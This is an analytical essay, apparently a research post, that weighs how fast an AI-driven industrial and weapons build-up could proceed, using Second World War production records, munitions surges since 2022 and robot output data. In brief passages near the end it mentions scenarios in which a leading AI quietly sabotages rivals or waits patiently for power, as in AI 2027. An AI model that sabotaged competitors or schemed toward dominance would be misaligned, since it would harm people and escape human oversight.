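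Contemporaries were less impressed by Willow Run's speed than later writers have been. Detroit's newspapers attacked Ford for taking so long, and critics nicknamed the plant "Willit Run?". Time's *Production Fact Fancy*, a report from early in the rearmament drive, had already warned readers not to expect overnight miracles from the car industry. Ford had broken ground on an $11 million aircraft-engine plant before it had the contract, yet the magazine thought production was unlikely to begin before the following August. Time also reported on a wartime visit to Willow Run by Charles E. Wilson, vice chairman of the War Production Board, which ran the industrial war effort. Wilson promised 500 bombers a month by the next snowfall, but the plant fell short of that rate even in April 1944.

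The main cause of delay was the difficulty of making an unfamiliar product. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, describes tooling as a very serious problem for any industry making a complicated military item for the first time. The War Department had understood this since 1927, when it began asking for permission to place "educational orders", small production contracts that would give factories practice before a war. At Willow Run, Ford replaced the soft metal dies that aircraft makers used to shape aluminium with hard steel ones. Steel dies were more precise and lasted longer, but durable dies are an expensive choice when the armed forces keep changing the design. Ford also struggled to keep workers, and as many as half quit in a single month.

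Superintelligence could plausibly have helped with much of this, for example by anticipating how aluminium behaves under a steel die and by training new workers faster. But Ford also had an advantage that OpenBrain would lack, because another company, Consolidated, had already designed and flown the B-24. In the scenario, factories would have to tool up for robots that nobody had built before, possibly with frequent design changes as the AI improved. An AI that designed the robots to suit the available machinery might avoid some of this difficulty.

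### Slow starts and shortages

In May 1940, while Germany was invading France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build that many (Ilzetzki 2023, *Learning by Necessity*). In 1944 alone, American factories built about twice that number. The episode shows that a production target can be achievable even when current capacity looks too small.

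The expansion began slowly, though. According to Alexander Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), barely 5 percent of the defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by December 1941, and factories had completed only one in twelve of the more than 300,000 aircraft they would build. Hardly anything was rationed yet except machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes parts for other machines. They ran short while the arms programme was still quite small, which matters for the idea of an industrial explosion because machine tools are needed to make more machine tools.

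Mobilisation looks much faster when measured from Pearl Harbor, because that leaves out earlier preparation. Field dates its peak to November 1943, 23 months after the attack, but much of that growth depended on work already done, including plants that Britain and France had helped to pay for. Ford had broken ground at Willow Run eight months before the United States entered the war.

Other shortages followed. *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) describes how Japan's conquest of the rubber-exporting regions of Southeast Asia in 1942 cut the United States off from 97 percent of its natural rubber. German submarines stopped the tankers that carried oil from Texas and Louisiana to the East Coast. Factories often halted for lack of materials or parts, and by mid-1943 labour was short as well. Firms responded by hoarding whatever they could get, which made the shortages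 worse.

An AI planner with access to data on every firm's stocks might prevent a good deal of hoarding by adjusting deliveries, but it could do less about a shortage like that of rubber. Denain and Rivière note that, even with massive government funding, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. This is roughly the kind of bottleneck Kokotajlo asked for, and it gives both sides a little support, because the lack of a single material did hold back the largest industrial economy in the world, but the country found a substitute and kept expanding in the meantime.

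### Did the pressure make factories more productive?

Historians agree that wartime output rose enormously, but disagree about whether factories also became better at turning labour and equipment into goods. The usual measure of this is total factor productivity, or output relative to a combined index of labour and capital. For take-off scenarios, the answer affects how much of a rapid expansion could come from factories improving with experience and how much would need more workers, machines and floor space.

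Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, used monthly reports that the Army Air Forces collected from aircraft makers. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, in 204 combinations of plant and model. For each combination, plants recorded the hours of work that went into the last aircraft they delivered that month. Ilzetzki measured capital by factory floor space, so he could compare the number of aircraft built with the physical inputs used, without relying on wartime prices.

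Earlier studies of "learning by doing" had found that plants with more cumulative output were more productive, but this could easily be because the government gave more orders to plants that were already good. In Ilzetzki's data, plants that went on to accumulate more output were already more productive well beforehand. He therefore predicted each plant's orders from the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers or trainers. The balance between those types depended on military strategy. A decision to send more bombers over Germany, for example, raised orders at a bomber plant whether or not that plant was doing well.

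He found that each 1 percent increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were already using their equipment and workers intensively than in other plants. He calls this "learning by necessity". Plants under pressure moved from near-handmade production to assembly lines, sent more work to outside suppliers and worked harder to limit absenteeism.

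The effect is substantial, but it would not produce a rapid expansion by itself. If the relationship held for a doubling of orders, productivity would rise by about 26 percent (2^(1/3) = 1.26), so the plant would still need about 59 percent more labour and floor space to double its output (2 / 1.26 = 1.59). The industry as a whole also grew through both higher productivity and more labour and floor space. From January 1942 to the peak, the number of aircraft produced rose about 3.5-fold, while hours worked and floor space rose about 2.5-fold.

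*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, which would leave it nearly a fifth lower. Between 1941 and 1948 it fell by 1.4 percent a year, after rising by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. The yearly figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) show a sharp drop in 1942, then some gains from learning, and another decline in 1944 and 1945.

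Field's main explanation is that manufacturers had to switch from goods they knew well to unfamiliar ones. He illustrates this with an imaginary economy that makes only heavy bombers. Costs fall steadily while it produces the B-24, rise sharply when it retools for the B-29, and then fall steadily again. Productivity improves in almost every month, yet it could be lower at the end than at the beginning.

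Whether it is lower depends on how many B-24s one B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much on average and had a longer range, a larger payload and a pressurised cabin. If it was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen after adjusting for quality. There was no market price to settle the question, because the government was the only buyer, and munitions made up about 40 percent of manufacturing output in 1944. Field adjusts for inflation using consumer prices. Decades after the war, the government extended an official price index for defence goods back to the war years. That index shows prices falling, so using it would raise the estimates of wartime output and productivity. Field therefore puts more weight on the comparison of 1941 with 1948, when most output was civilian, but the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced.

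It could well be true that aircraft plants learned quickly while manufacturing as a whole lost ground, because the two estimates cover different things. Ilzetzki compares production lines with one another, so his estimate excludes anything that affected all of them in the same month, such as a nationwide shortage. He also follows each model separately, which leaves out the productivity lost in switching from one model to the next. His totals start in January 1942, when many plants were still starting up. Field's estimate includes both the shortages and the switching.

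For a company converting car plants to robots, Field's result probably matters more in the first year and Ilzetzki's matters more later. Workers and managers would start with an unfamiliar product and low productivity, then improve as orders piled up. If superintelligence kept producing better robot designs, the factories could face the B-24 to B-29 problem repeatedly, and would have to choose between long runs of an outdated robot and frequent stops to retool for a better one.

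### How much do demand shocks speed up production?

Willow Run is a single plant, remembered because it eventually succeeded. In their April 2026 report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière use a broader set of cases. They compare growth in production before and after demand shocks, which are sudden large rises in how much buyers want. They measure growth with the yearly multiplier, which is one year's output divided by the previous year's. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

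| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Ratio of after to before | Doubling time of yearly output, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | under 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 | just over 5 months |
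| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock makes the yearly multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Four of the six rows fall within that range. Synthetic rubber is far above it, as expected for an industry that started from almost nothing. FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video feed, are below it. The drone row is also hard to reconcile with their report's description of output climbing from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year, because growth of 32 percent a year only triples output in four years.

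A ratio of 1.4 to 2.2 applies to the whole multiplier, not just to the growth above 1, so the growth rate rises by a larger factor. US fighter production went from growing 25 percent a year to 180 percent a year, and its doubling time fell from about three years to eight months.

The yearly output of quadruped robots, for example, the four-legged machines that companies use for inspection and security, now doubles about every ten months, which means it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. A shock that multiplied this factor by 1.4 would raise it to 3.2, and output would double about every seven months. A shock that multiplied it by 2.2 would raise it to 5.1, and output would double about every five months. Over three years, output would grow about 12-fold on the existing trend, 33-fold with the smaller shock and 130-fold with the larger one.

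The upper end is somewhat doubtful because it comes from fighter planes, whose output was growing by only 25 percent a year before the shock, and a small multiplier is easier to double than a large one. US tanks are a closer match because their output was already growing 2.57-fold a year. If quadrupeds had the same ratio as tanks, their multiplier would be about 4, and output would double every six months.

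Expansion could be faster than this range because, as Denain and Rivière note, robots able to replace much of the world's manual labour could create a far larger demand shock than any in the table. They also assume that human managers run everything, and mostly set aside robots that help to build robots. Expansion could be slower because wartime governments had unusual powers, which they acknowledge, and because they looked for cases in which a shock had forced a rapid increase in production. This would have excluded industries that received urgent orders and failed to expand.

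The table can also be used to check the fivefold speed-up. At its wartime rate, US tank production doubled in a little under six months. Five times that rate would mean doubling about every five weeks, almost exactly the pace required in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for production to rise from 100,000 robots a month to a million in about four months. The same speed-up would give a doubling time of seven weeks for US fighters and eleven for Soviet tanks. The scenario therefore requires a fivefold speed-up over one of the fastest expansions of the war rather than a typical one.

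### Redirecting industry and multiplying it

Weapons production could grow so quickly because it could draw on the rest of the economy. By Ilzetzki's figures, government purchases rose from 9 percent of GDP at the start of the war to 44 percent in 1945. The government's share grew almost fivefold, which could not happen again because a second such rise would take it above 100 percent. The economy was already close to full employment when the United States entered the war, so most of the later increase had to come from longer hours or from moving people and materials out of civilian work.

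The stock of factories and equipment grew much more slowly than the output of weapons. In Field's estimates, government-owned plant added 8 percent to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944. Even with this large building programme, the capital that manufacturers used grew by an average of 6.75 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. At that rate it would double in about ten years, whereas tank output had doubled in less than six months.

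An industrial explosion requires the stock of machines to double quickly and repeatedly. The war can't show whether that is possible, because nobody was trying to do it. Bombers don't help to build more bomber plants. Willow Run completed its last aircraft on 24 June 1945, according to the Ann Arbor District Library, and the nearly 9,000 Liberators it built added nothing to industrial capacity. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, most new capacity goes into building more capacity, and robots relieve the kind of labour shortage that held back American factories from 1943.

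Kokotajlo uses the war as a precedent only for the opening phase, which he describes in the interview as a human "wartime-economy thing" that comes before robots build better robots. The precedent is fairly strong for that phase, and makes it believable that a determined government or a very rich company could convert a large part of an existing industry to making robots within two or three years, perhaps sooner with much better management. After that, the robot economy would run out of plants to convert and idle equipment to buy. Its growth would then depend on how long a set of factories takes to produce another set, which has never been tested in a wartime economy.

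## Weapons production and what a lead in it is worth

In *AI 2027*, the arms race begins in mid-2028, when Agent-5 promises American commanders that "within a few months" they will have weapons that can withstand anything China builds, including new drones, hypersonic missiles and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. In 2029, both countries have swarms of very small drones, larger drones that hunt them, interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and missiles that are harder to intercept. They then agree to end the build-up, which has therefore taken between six and eighteen months from Agent-5's promise.

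The story gives no totals for these weapons. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland list five ideas for what Agent-5 might offer the military. Three use Agent-5 itself for intelligence analysis, command and espionage, which need computing power but no new factories. The only quantity in the list is a few thousand undersea drones for following enemy submarines, a small number compared with a million robots a month. AI could therefore strengthen a country's military considerably before an industrial explosion had produced much.

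Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, imagines a far larger build-up in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025). In one of its two branches, China has nearly a billion robots of all kinds when it develops superintelligence in 2035, and the numbers of robots and drones then double every month. Dean wrote the story on three Sundays, calls it not very well researched, and doesn't explain how he arrived at the monthly doubling. That rate could only hold briefly, because a year of it would turn a billion robots into four trillion, about 500 for every person alive.

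### From a design to a stockpile

A new weapon normally goes through four stages before an army has it in quantity. Engineers design it, then build and test prototypes, usually finding faults that require them to revise the design. The armed forces then certify it as safe and reliable enough to issue, and factories mass-produce it.

*AI 2027* gives reasons for shortening three of these stages. Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so half a year gives it the equivalent of a century for design work. Certification takes less time because fear of China persuades generals to set aside their doubts, and because governments waive red tape in the special zones. Production is faster because existing factories are converted. Medicines in the same scenario still move through the US drug regulator at a speed *AI 2027* calls excruciatingly slow. Removing official delays therefore seems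 to require a frightened government as well as a brilliant designer.

The argument for a speed-up is weaker for testing. Simulation could replace many tests, especially of software and of parts whose behaviour engineers already understand well, but engineers still have to fire a new rocket motor to check the simulation. If a hypothetical missile needs five rounds of testing, and each round takes four weeks to build corrected prototypes and two weeks to fire them, testing takes 30 weeks, however quickly the AI decides what to change. Better predictions or testing several variants at once would reduce the number of rounds. For a small drone made from standard parts, a round might take two days, so five rounds would take ten days.

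The "within a few months" timeline is therefore plausible for a first batch of cheap drones, but much harder to believe for a new interceptor that has to hit a missile in flight.

### What arms makers have managed since 2022

Weapons production for Ukraine and its allies since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 shows how fast output grows when demand jumps and the rest of the economy carries on as usual. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base*, a US National Defense University article comparing four munitions, calls this a surge, to distinguish it from a mobilisation of the civilian economy like that of the 1940s. Most of the weapons were existing designs, so their production history can't show how fast a new design could reach the factory.

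| Weapon | Growth in yearly output | Doubling time of yearly output | What probably set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones, worldwide | 32 percent a year, observed | 30 months | Supply of commercial parts |
| Artillery shells, US and EU | 70 percent a year, observed | 16 months | Plant for making and filling shells |
| Patriot interceptors, US | 600 to 2,000 over seven years, planned | 4 years | Contracts, rocket motors, seekers |
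| THAAD interceptors, US | 96 to 400 over seven years, planned | 3.4 years | Contracts, specialised components |

The growth rates for drones and shells are from Epoch AI's comparison of demand shocks. The drone figure may understate the growth in military drone production, because the worldwide count includes many drones unrelated to the war. If military workshops had made 100,000 drones in one year and 2 million three years later, their output would have doubled about every eight months. Denain and Rivière observe that drone production can scale up without purpose-built factories, whose construction is the longest delay in most other kinds of arms production.

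Shells are simple too, but a workshop can't forge thousands of steel bodies or safely fill them with explosive. A government that wants many more shells has to pay for heavy equipment and explosives plants and wait for them to be built. Even so, output growing at 70 percent a year triples in about two years, considerably faster than any planned increase in interceptor production.

The best-documented interceptor is the PAC-3 MSE, which the Patriot air-defence system fires to destroy incoming missiles by hitting them. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin agreed to raise yearly production from 600 to 2,000 over seven years (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). The wars in Ukraine and Iran have pushed up demand much faster than that. The US Army and Navy asked for 341 missiles for fiscal year 2026 and 3,203 for 2027, so even 2,000 a year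 would cover less than two-thirds of the 2027 request. *Lockheed Martin to triple PAC-3 MSE missile output* (Singsit, 2026) gives 2030 as the date for tripling capacity. If Lockheed reached 2,000 a year by the end of 2030, production would double in just under three years, compared with about four on the seven-year schedule.

This requires several suppliers to expand together. L3Harris, which makes the rocket motors, broke ground on two new plants in Arkansas in June 2026 and expects both to be operating by 2027. Boeing has a separate seven-year contract to triple its output of seekers, the devices in the nose that find and track the target. The scarcest part limits how many missiles Lockheed can deliver, so if it had motors for 2,000 missiles but seekers for only 1,200, it could complete 1,200.

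Contracts explain more of the seven years than construction does, since the Arkansas plants should take eighteen months at most to build. The Pentagon's agreements guarantee minimum yearly purchases, which lets manufacturers hire workers, buy materials early and modernise their plants, according to UNN's *The United States will triple production of missiles for Patriot*. But Congress still has to fund the deals, and UNN's *Boeing to triple production of guidance heads for Patriot missiles*, relaying Reuters, reports industry warnings that companies may be unable to invest on a large scale until it does.

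How quickly munitions can be replaced also depends on past orders. In Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026), Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that replacing the munitions used against Iran will take between one and five years. The JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, is among the quicker ones to replace because the US has bought it steadily for years. Patriot interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles will take four or five years because the US has not been buying them in large numbers. Even replacing the 1,100 JASSMs that US forces used would take about 27 months at the 2026 delivery rate of 484 a year, based on the CSIS figures in Defence Industry Europe's *CSIS report says rebuilding U.S. advanced weapons stockpiles after Iran war*. In January 2026 the Pentagon agreed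 to quadruple production of THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot, but it won't have replaced the interceptors used in the war until the end of 2029, according to Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*.

CSIS concludes that the main constraint is time, not money. That is compatible with the complaints about Congress, because a lack of money can delay the start of an expansion even when more money can't speed it up later.

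In the scenarios, governments are frightened and investors have trillions to spend, so delays from contracts and budgets would largely disappear. The seven-year agreements therefore understate how quickly superintelligence could expand production. But new weapons would have no existing production line, and Cancian's comparison suggests that having an active line saves years.

### Cheap drones and complex missiles

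Because these growth rates differ so much, giving one speed for "weapons production" is misleading. Giangreco puts the cost of a PAC-3 MSE interceptor at around $4 million and that of an Iranian Shahed attack drone at about $35,000, so one interceptor costs as much as 114 drones. Production of 2,000 interceptors a year is between five and six a day. An air defence that used them against cheap drones would soon run out, however fast interceptor production was growing.

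CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* therefore recommends a mixture of advanced and affordable missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 report *Out of Ammo* examines what the US could build within two years to defeat a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It finds that existing types of weapon can't meet the need on their own, because they take a long time to produce and materials and workers are in short supply, so it concentrates on cheaper precision weapons.

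Cheap weapons also let new companies enter the defence industry. About 5,000 firms became defence contractors for the first time in each of the fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*. Pentagon spending on non-traditional contractors has grown more slowly, taking ten years to double.

A drone can't do everything a missile does. Hardly any cheap aircraft could catch a ballistic missile, and many long-range strikes need more speed or explosive than a small drone can carry. AI might close some of this gap if its better control made cheap seekers and simple engines good enough. But in the first year or two after AGI, an industrial power would probably add millions of small drones long before it could add tens of thousands of advanced interceptors.

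### Arming now or expanding first

A government with a robot economy would also have to decide how much of it to devote to arms. In *AI 2027*, most new capacity goes into building more capacity, which can eventually yield more arms than starting arms production immediately. If the original factories can make one unit of arms a year, making only arms for three years yields three units. If the country instead spends the first two years building factories, doubling capacity each year, it can make four units in the third year.

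| Policy | Arms after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Capacity after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Half arms, half expansion | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Two years of expansion, then arms | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The country that expands its industry first has more weapons and factories after three years than the country that makes only weapons, but it is weaker for most of that time. It produces no new weapons for the first two years, and its stock overtakes the other country's only after two years and eight months. Splitting capacity evenly between factories and weapons avoids the two years without new weapons. If capacity then grows at half the full rate, the country ends the three years with slightly fewer weapons than if it had made only weapons, but with nearly three times the industry.

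Retooling could also easily erase the gain from waiting, because factories that make excavators and robot arms need new tooling before they can make missiles. If retooling stopped production for three months, the last year would yield three units instead of four, and the country would have no more weapons than if it had armed from the beginning. Designing the plants for both purposes would avoid part of this delay, and the delay would be shorter for small drones than for missiles.

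The best time to switch from expanding industry to making weapons depends on how fast capacity doubles. Suppose a war is H years away, capacity doubles every T years, and the country switches with x years left. Its stock of new weapons when the war begins is proportional to x × 2^((H − x)/T). Switching later gives the country more capacity but less time to use it, and the stock is largest when x = T / ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. If capacity doubles every year, the country should switch about 17 months before the war. If it doubles every two years, the country should switch almost three years before, so a country that expects to fight in three years gains practically nothing by expanding first.

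For an industry that doubles every four years, as planned for Patriot interceptors, the same formula gives almost six years. The Council on Foreign Relations assumes a window of two years, so by this arithmetic it is right to focus on weapons that factories can make now. Expanding first makes sense only if capacity doubles very fast or the war is a long way off, and governments that don't intend to start a war seldom know when it will begin.

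Improving technology is a reason to wait longer before switching to weapons production. If AI makes each year's drones far better than the previous year's, weapons from the first year may be obsolete by the third. The prospect of better weapons could also tempt a government to keep postponing the switch.

### What a head start is worth

Binder argues that a country with fully automated industry could make more of every type of weapon than its rivals. Because robots would staff the arms factories and replace a growing share of soldiers, even a thinly populated country could become a great military power. Binder estimates that a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production. More generally, if two countries begin with equal industries and the same doubling time T, a head start of h years makes the leader's output 2^(h/T) times as large as its rival's.

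| Head start | Doubling every month | Every 3 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 times | 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 64 times | 4 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 years | about 17 million times | 256 times | 4 times | 2 times |

At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, a lead of a few months is worth very little. Such a lead becomes overwhelming only if industry doubles every few months or faster, and growth that fast would soon reach physical limits, as the figure of 17 million shows.

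The fourfold figure also holds only if the leader is already growing at full speed. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time, so a two-year lead at the start of the transition would give the leader only 1.4 times as much electricity as a rival. The number of robots would grow faster because it starts from a tiny base, but that growth would still require electricity.

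The assumption of equal industries is also generous. In Dean's summary of the years 2028 to 2030, China has five times as much robot and energy capacity as the US, but a fifth of the capital and computing power. Even a country that doubles its industrial output every year would need a head start of more than two years to make up a fivefold deficit, which takes 2.3 doublings.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

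Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers what happens if AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets larger. He illustrates it with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is always k times current output, so the larger country grows faster and pulls away. If one country begins with an output of 2 and grows at 20 percent a year, another with an output of 1 grows at 10 percent. After four years the first has reached 10 and the second about 1.7, and a twofold lead has become sixfold. (The formula goes to infinity in year five, so it can describe only the early part of such an expansion.)

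Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. A leader with a quarter of world output would face a bloc three times its size. Davidson therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. He finds it plausible that the US could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the US from about a quarter to about 70 percent. This works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, since a share of a quarter cannot itself rise eightfold. The ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US 73 percent. The US and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

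The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that countries that are behind can copy a new robot by taking it apart instead of inventing their own. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are also outside the US, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign manufacturers build the new machines abroad. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. This would mean blocking profitable sales, which American companies would resist.

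An *AI 2027* co-author disagreed in the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The co-author argued that if technology advances a hundred times faster than usual in the leading country and others still copy it at human speed, their copies will arrive too late to matter. A six-month lead would then be like 50 years of ordinary military progress. On this view, even Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead in the intelligence explosion, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson replied that AI would help with copying as well as inventing. He accepted that a leader could win by acquiring more than half of the world's useful machines before the others caught up, but doubted that the number of machines would double in under three months so soon after the intelligence explosion.

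Suppose a country owns a quarter of the world's machines and everybody else's stock stands still for six months. By the formula for head starts, the country would finish with 57 percent of the total if its stock doubled every three months, and 32 percent if it doubled every year. A country with half a percent of the world's machines would have to double its stock about every 24 days to pass one half. The case for a small country winning this way therefore depends on growth far faster than anything Binder calculates. The comparison with 50 years of military progress has a similar weakness, because speeding up research a hundredfold doesn't speed up factory construction a hundredfold.

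In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that authoritarian states may have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and so could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance. Davidson's argument about copying suggests one way this might happen, since an authoritarian government can more easily forbid its companies to sell abroad. Dean's story suggests another, in which take-off is slow and China wins by building more of nearly everything. He expects a slow take-off to favour China because it has more robots and more people to put AI to use, and a fast one to favour the US because it begins with more computing power.

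This advantage is far from certain. The US in the 1940s showed that a democracy can direct its industry towards a single purpose when it feels threatened. In *AI 2027*, both governments waive their rules at about the same time. China's current lead in manufacturing may matter more than its form of government.

The podcast also suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. Davidson notes elsewhere that countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, so a doubling has usually come with about 30 years of new technology. But a country can also double its output by building a second set of the same factories, as in Binder's calculation. American GDP is eight times Britain's, which is three doublings, but British technology is not 90 years behind.

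### What rivals could do about it

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the *AI 2027* scenario assumes the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He points out that medicine in the same scenario can cure cancer by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors and air filters against a biological attack. He thinks defenders could match small killer drones in much the same way, and that software will eventually favour defence because developers with good AI can find flaws before they release a program.

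This argument doesn't require a perfect defence. A high chance that an attack would partly fail may be enough to deter an attacker who already holds a strong position and so has a lot to lose. Buterin names three conditions: local authorities must control their own physical security, the leading AI must not be able to disable everyone's defences by hacking, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody prepares.

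In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a series of forum comments, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could block any particular method of attack. He doubts that such a rival would exist, because he thinks power would already be too concentrated, and he expects that a defender six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several US companies were within three months of the lead, though at least one of them would still need an AI that really was on humanity's side. Davidson replies that the physical build-out would take years, so a six-month lead should not be decisive. Kokotajlo also concedes that real events would probably be messier than the scenario.

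Davidson's argument is stronger if we consider only industrial output, because a six-month lead at one doubling a year gives the leader only 1.4 times its rivals' output. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the leading AI outwitting or quietly sabotaging its rivals. How fast factories could produce the defences hardly matters if that AI controls the only companies able to build them.

Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to turning output into dominance. A country with four times as many drones as its rival still can't safely attack if the rival can destroy its cities. If the rival could launch 500 warheads and a defence stopped 99 percent of them, five would still get through. The scenarios deal with this by inventing defences. Kokotajlo and Lifland's undersea drones are meant to destroy missile submarines before they can retaliate. In Dean's story, China builds an air defence that can stop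 intercontinental missiles, and the US surrenders when it sees the system. Both defences are complex, and their owner would have to trust them to work almost perfectly the first time they were used against a real enemy. More factories could produce more interceptors, but they couldn't give the owner that confidence. *AI 2027* seems to recognise the problem, since it explains Agent-5's patience partly by the fact that people still have nuclear weapons.

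A rival might also attack before the leader has finished. Davidson sets military intervention aside, and his opponent in the forum discussion assumes that nobody attacks or blockades the leader. That is a large assumption, because a robot economy needs mines, power plants and huge factories, which are easy to see by satellite, and a government that believes it will be helpless in three years has a strong reason to act now. In Dean's story, the US attacks Chinese data centres with drones and robots smuggled into the country, but too few of the attacks succeed to stop China from training its superintelligence.

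The effect of an attack also depends on the doubling time. Destroying half of a country's factories sets it back by one doubling, and destroying three-quarters sets it back by two. With yearly doublings, an attacker would have to destroy three-quarters of the leader's industry to cancel a two-year lead, but only 29 percent to cancel a six-month lead. CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition* proposes judging a country's staying power by how quickly it can repair damage, how many suppliers can absorb shocks and how much allied capacity it can call on, as well as by how fast it makes weapons. A robot economy might repair damage quickly, since building factories would be its main strength. It would absorb shocks poorly if it were concentrated in a few special zones, and it would be most vulnerable in its first years, when a government that had chosen to expand industry before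 building weapons would have many new factories and few new weapons to protect them.

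## Surveys of robot factories and component supply

Wartime production records show how fast output can grow, but not which part of a robot would run short first. Denain and Rivière examine this in the rest of their survey for Epoch AI. They imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. Billions of people do physical work, so buyers would want far more robots than factories make, and production would take time to catch up.

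Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots because they expect these to matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots. They also assume that people run everything, so their estimates are a baseline to which the take-off scenarios add AI management and robot labour. The survey isn't entirely independent of those scenarios, since Romeo Dean's ideas inspired part of the work on components and Kokotajlo gave feedback.

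### What factories make now

| Kind of robot | World output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security, surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | Electronics and car manufacturing |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaning |
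| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | Various, with a recent surge in military use |

Denain and Rivière distrust a projection of about 75 million humanoids by 2031, which assumes that production keeps doubling every six months. Production can easily double quickly from so small a base, and purchases for research or publicity are weak evidence of demand for robots that can work. The quadruped trend is more reliable because customers already use quadrupeds for work. Chinese manufacturers also now sell quadrupeds for over 90 percent less than the American firm Boston Dynamics does.

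Humanoid production has kept growing quickly since the survey appeared in April 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of the year and projected more than 50,000 for the full year. That would be 3.1 times the 2025 figure, or a doubling about every seven months. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reported another 16,000 in the third quarter, which brought the nine-month total above 38,000.

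It is less clear what the new humanoids are used for. Counterpoint found that entertainment, performance, data production and research still accounted for over 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, with manufacturing at 13 percent and warehousing at 5 percent. A rival tracker, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 humanoids in the same period and assigned more than 70 percent to "industrial and commercial applications", according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms may simply classify uses differently, since a robot rented out to dance at a shopping centre could count as either entertainment or commercial use. By Counterpoint's figures, only about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months, and as late as the third quarter most such projects were still trials. The doubts about the humanoid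 trend therefore still apply, although the trend now starts from a somewhat larger base.

Industrial robots show no sign of a similar boom. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* forecasts that yearly installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 percent a year. At that rate, yearly installations would double in ten years.

### Building and staffing factories

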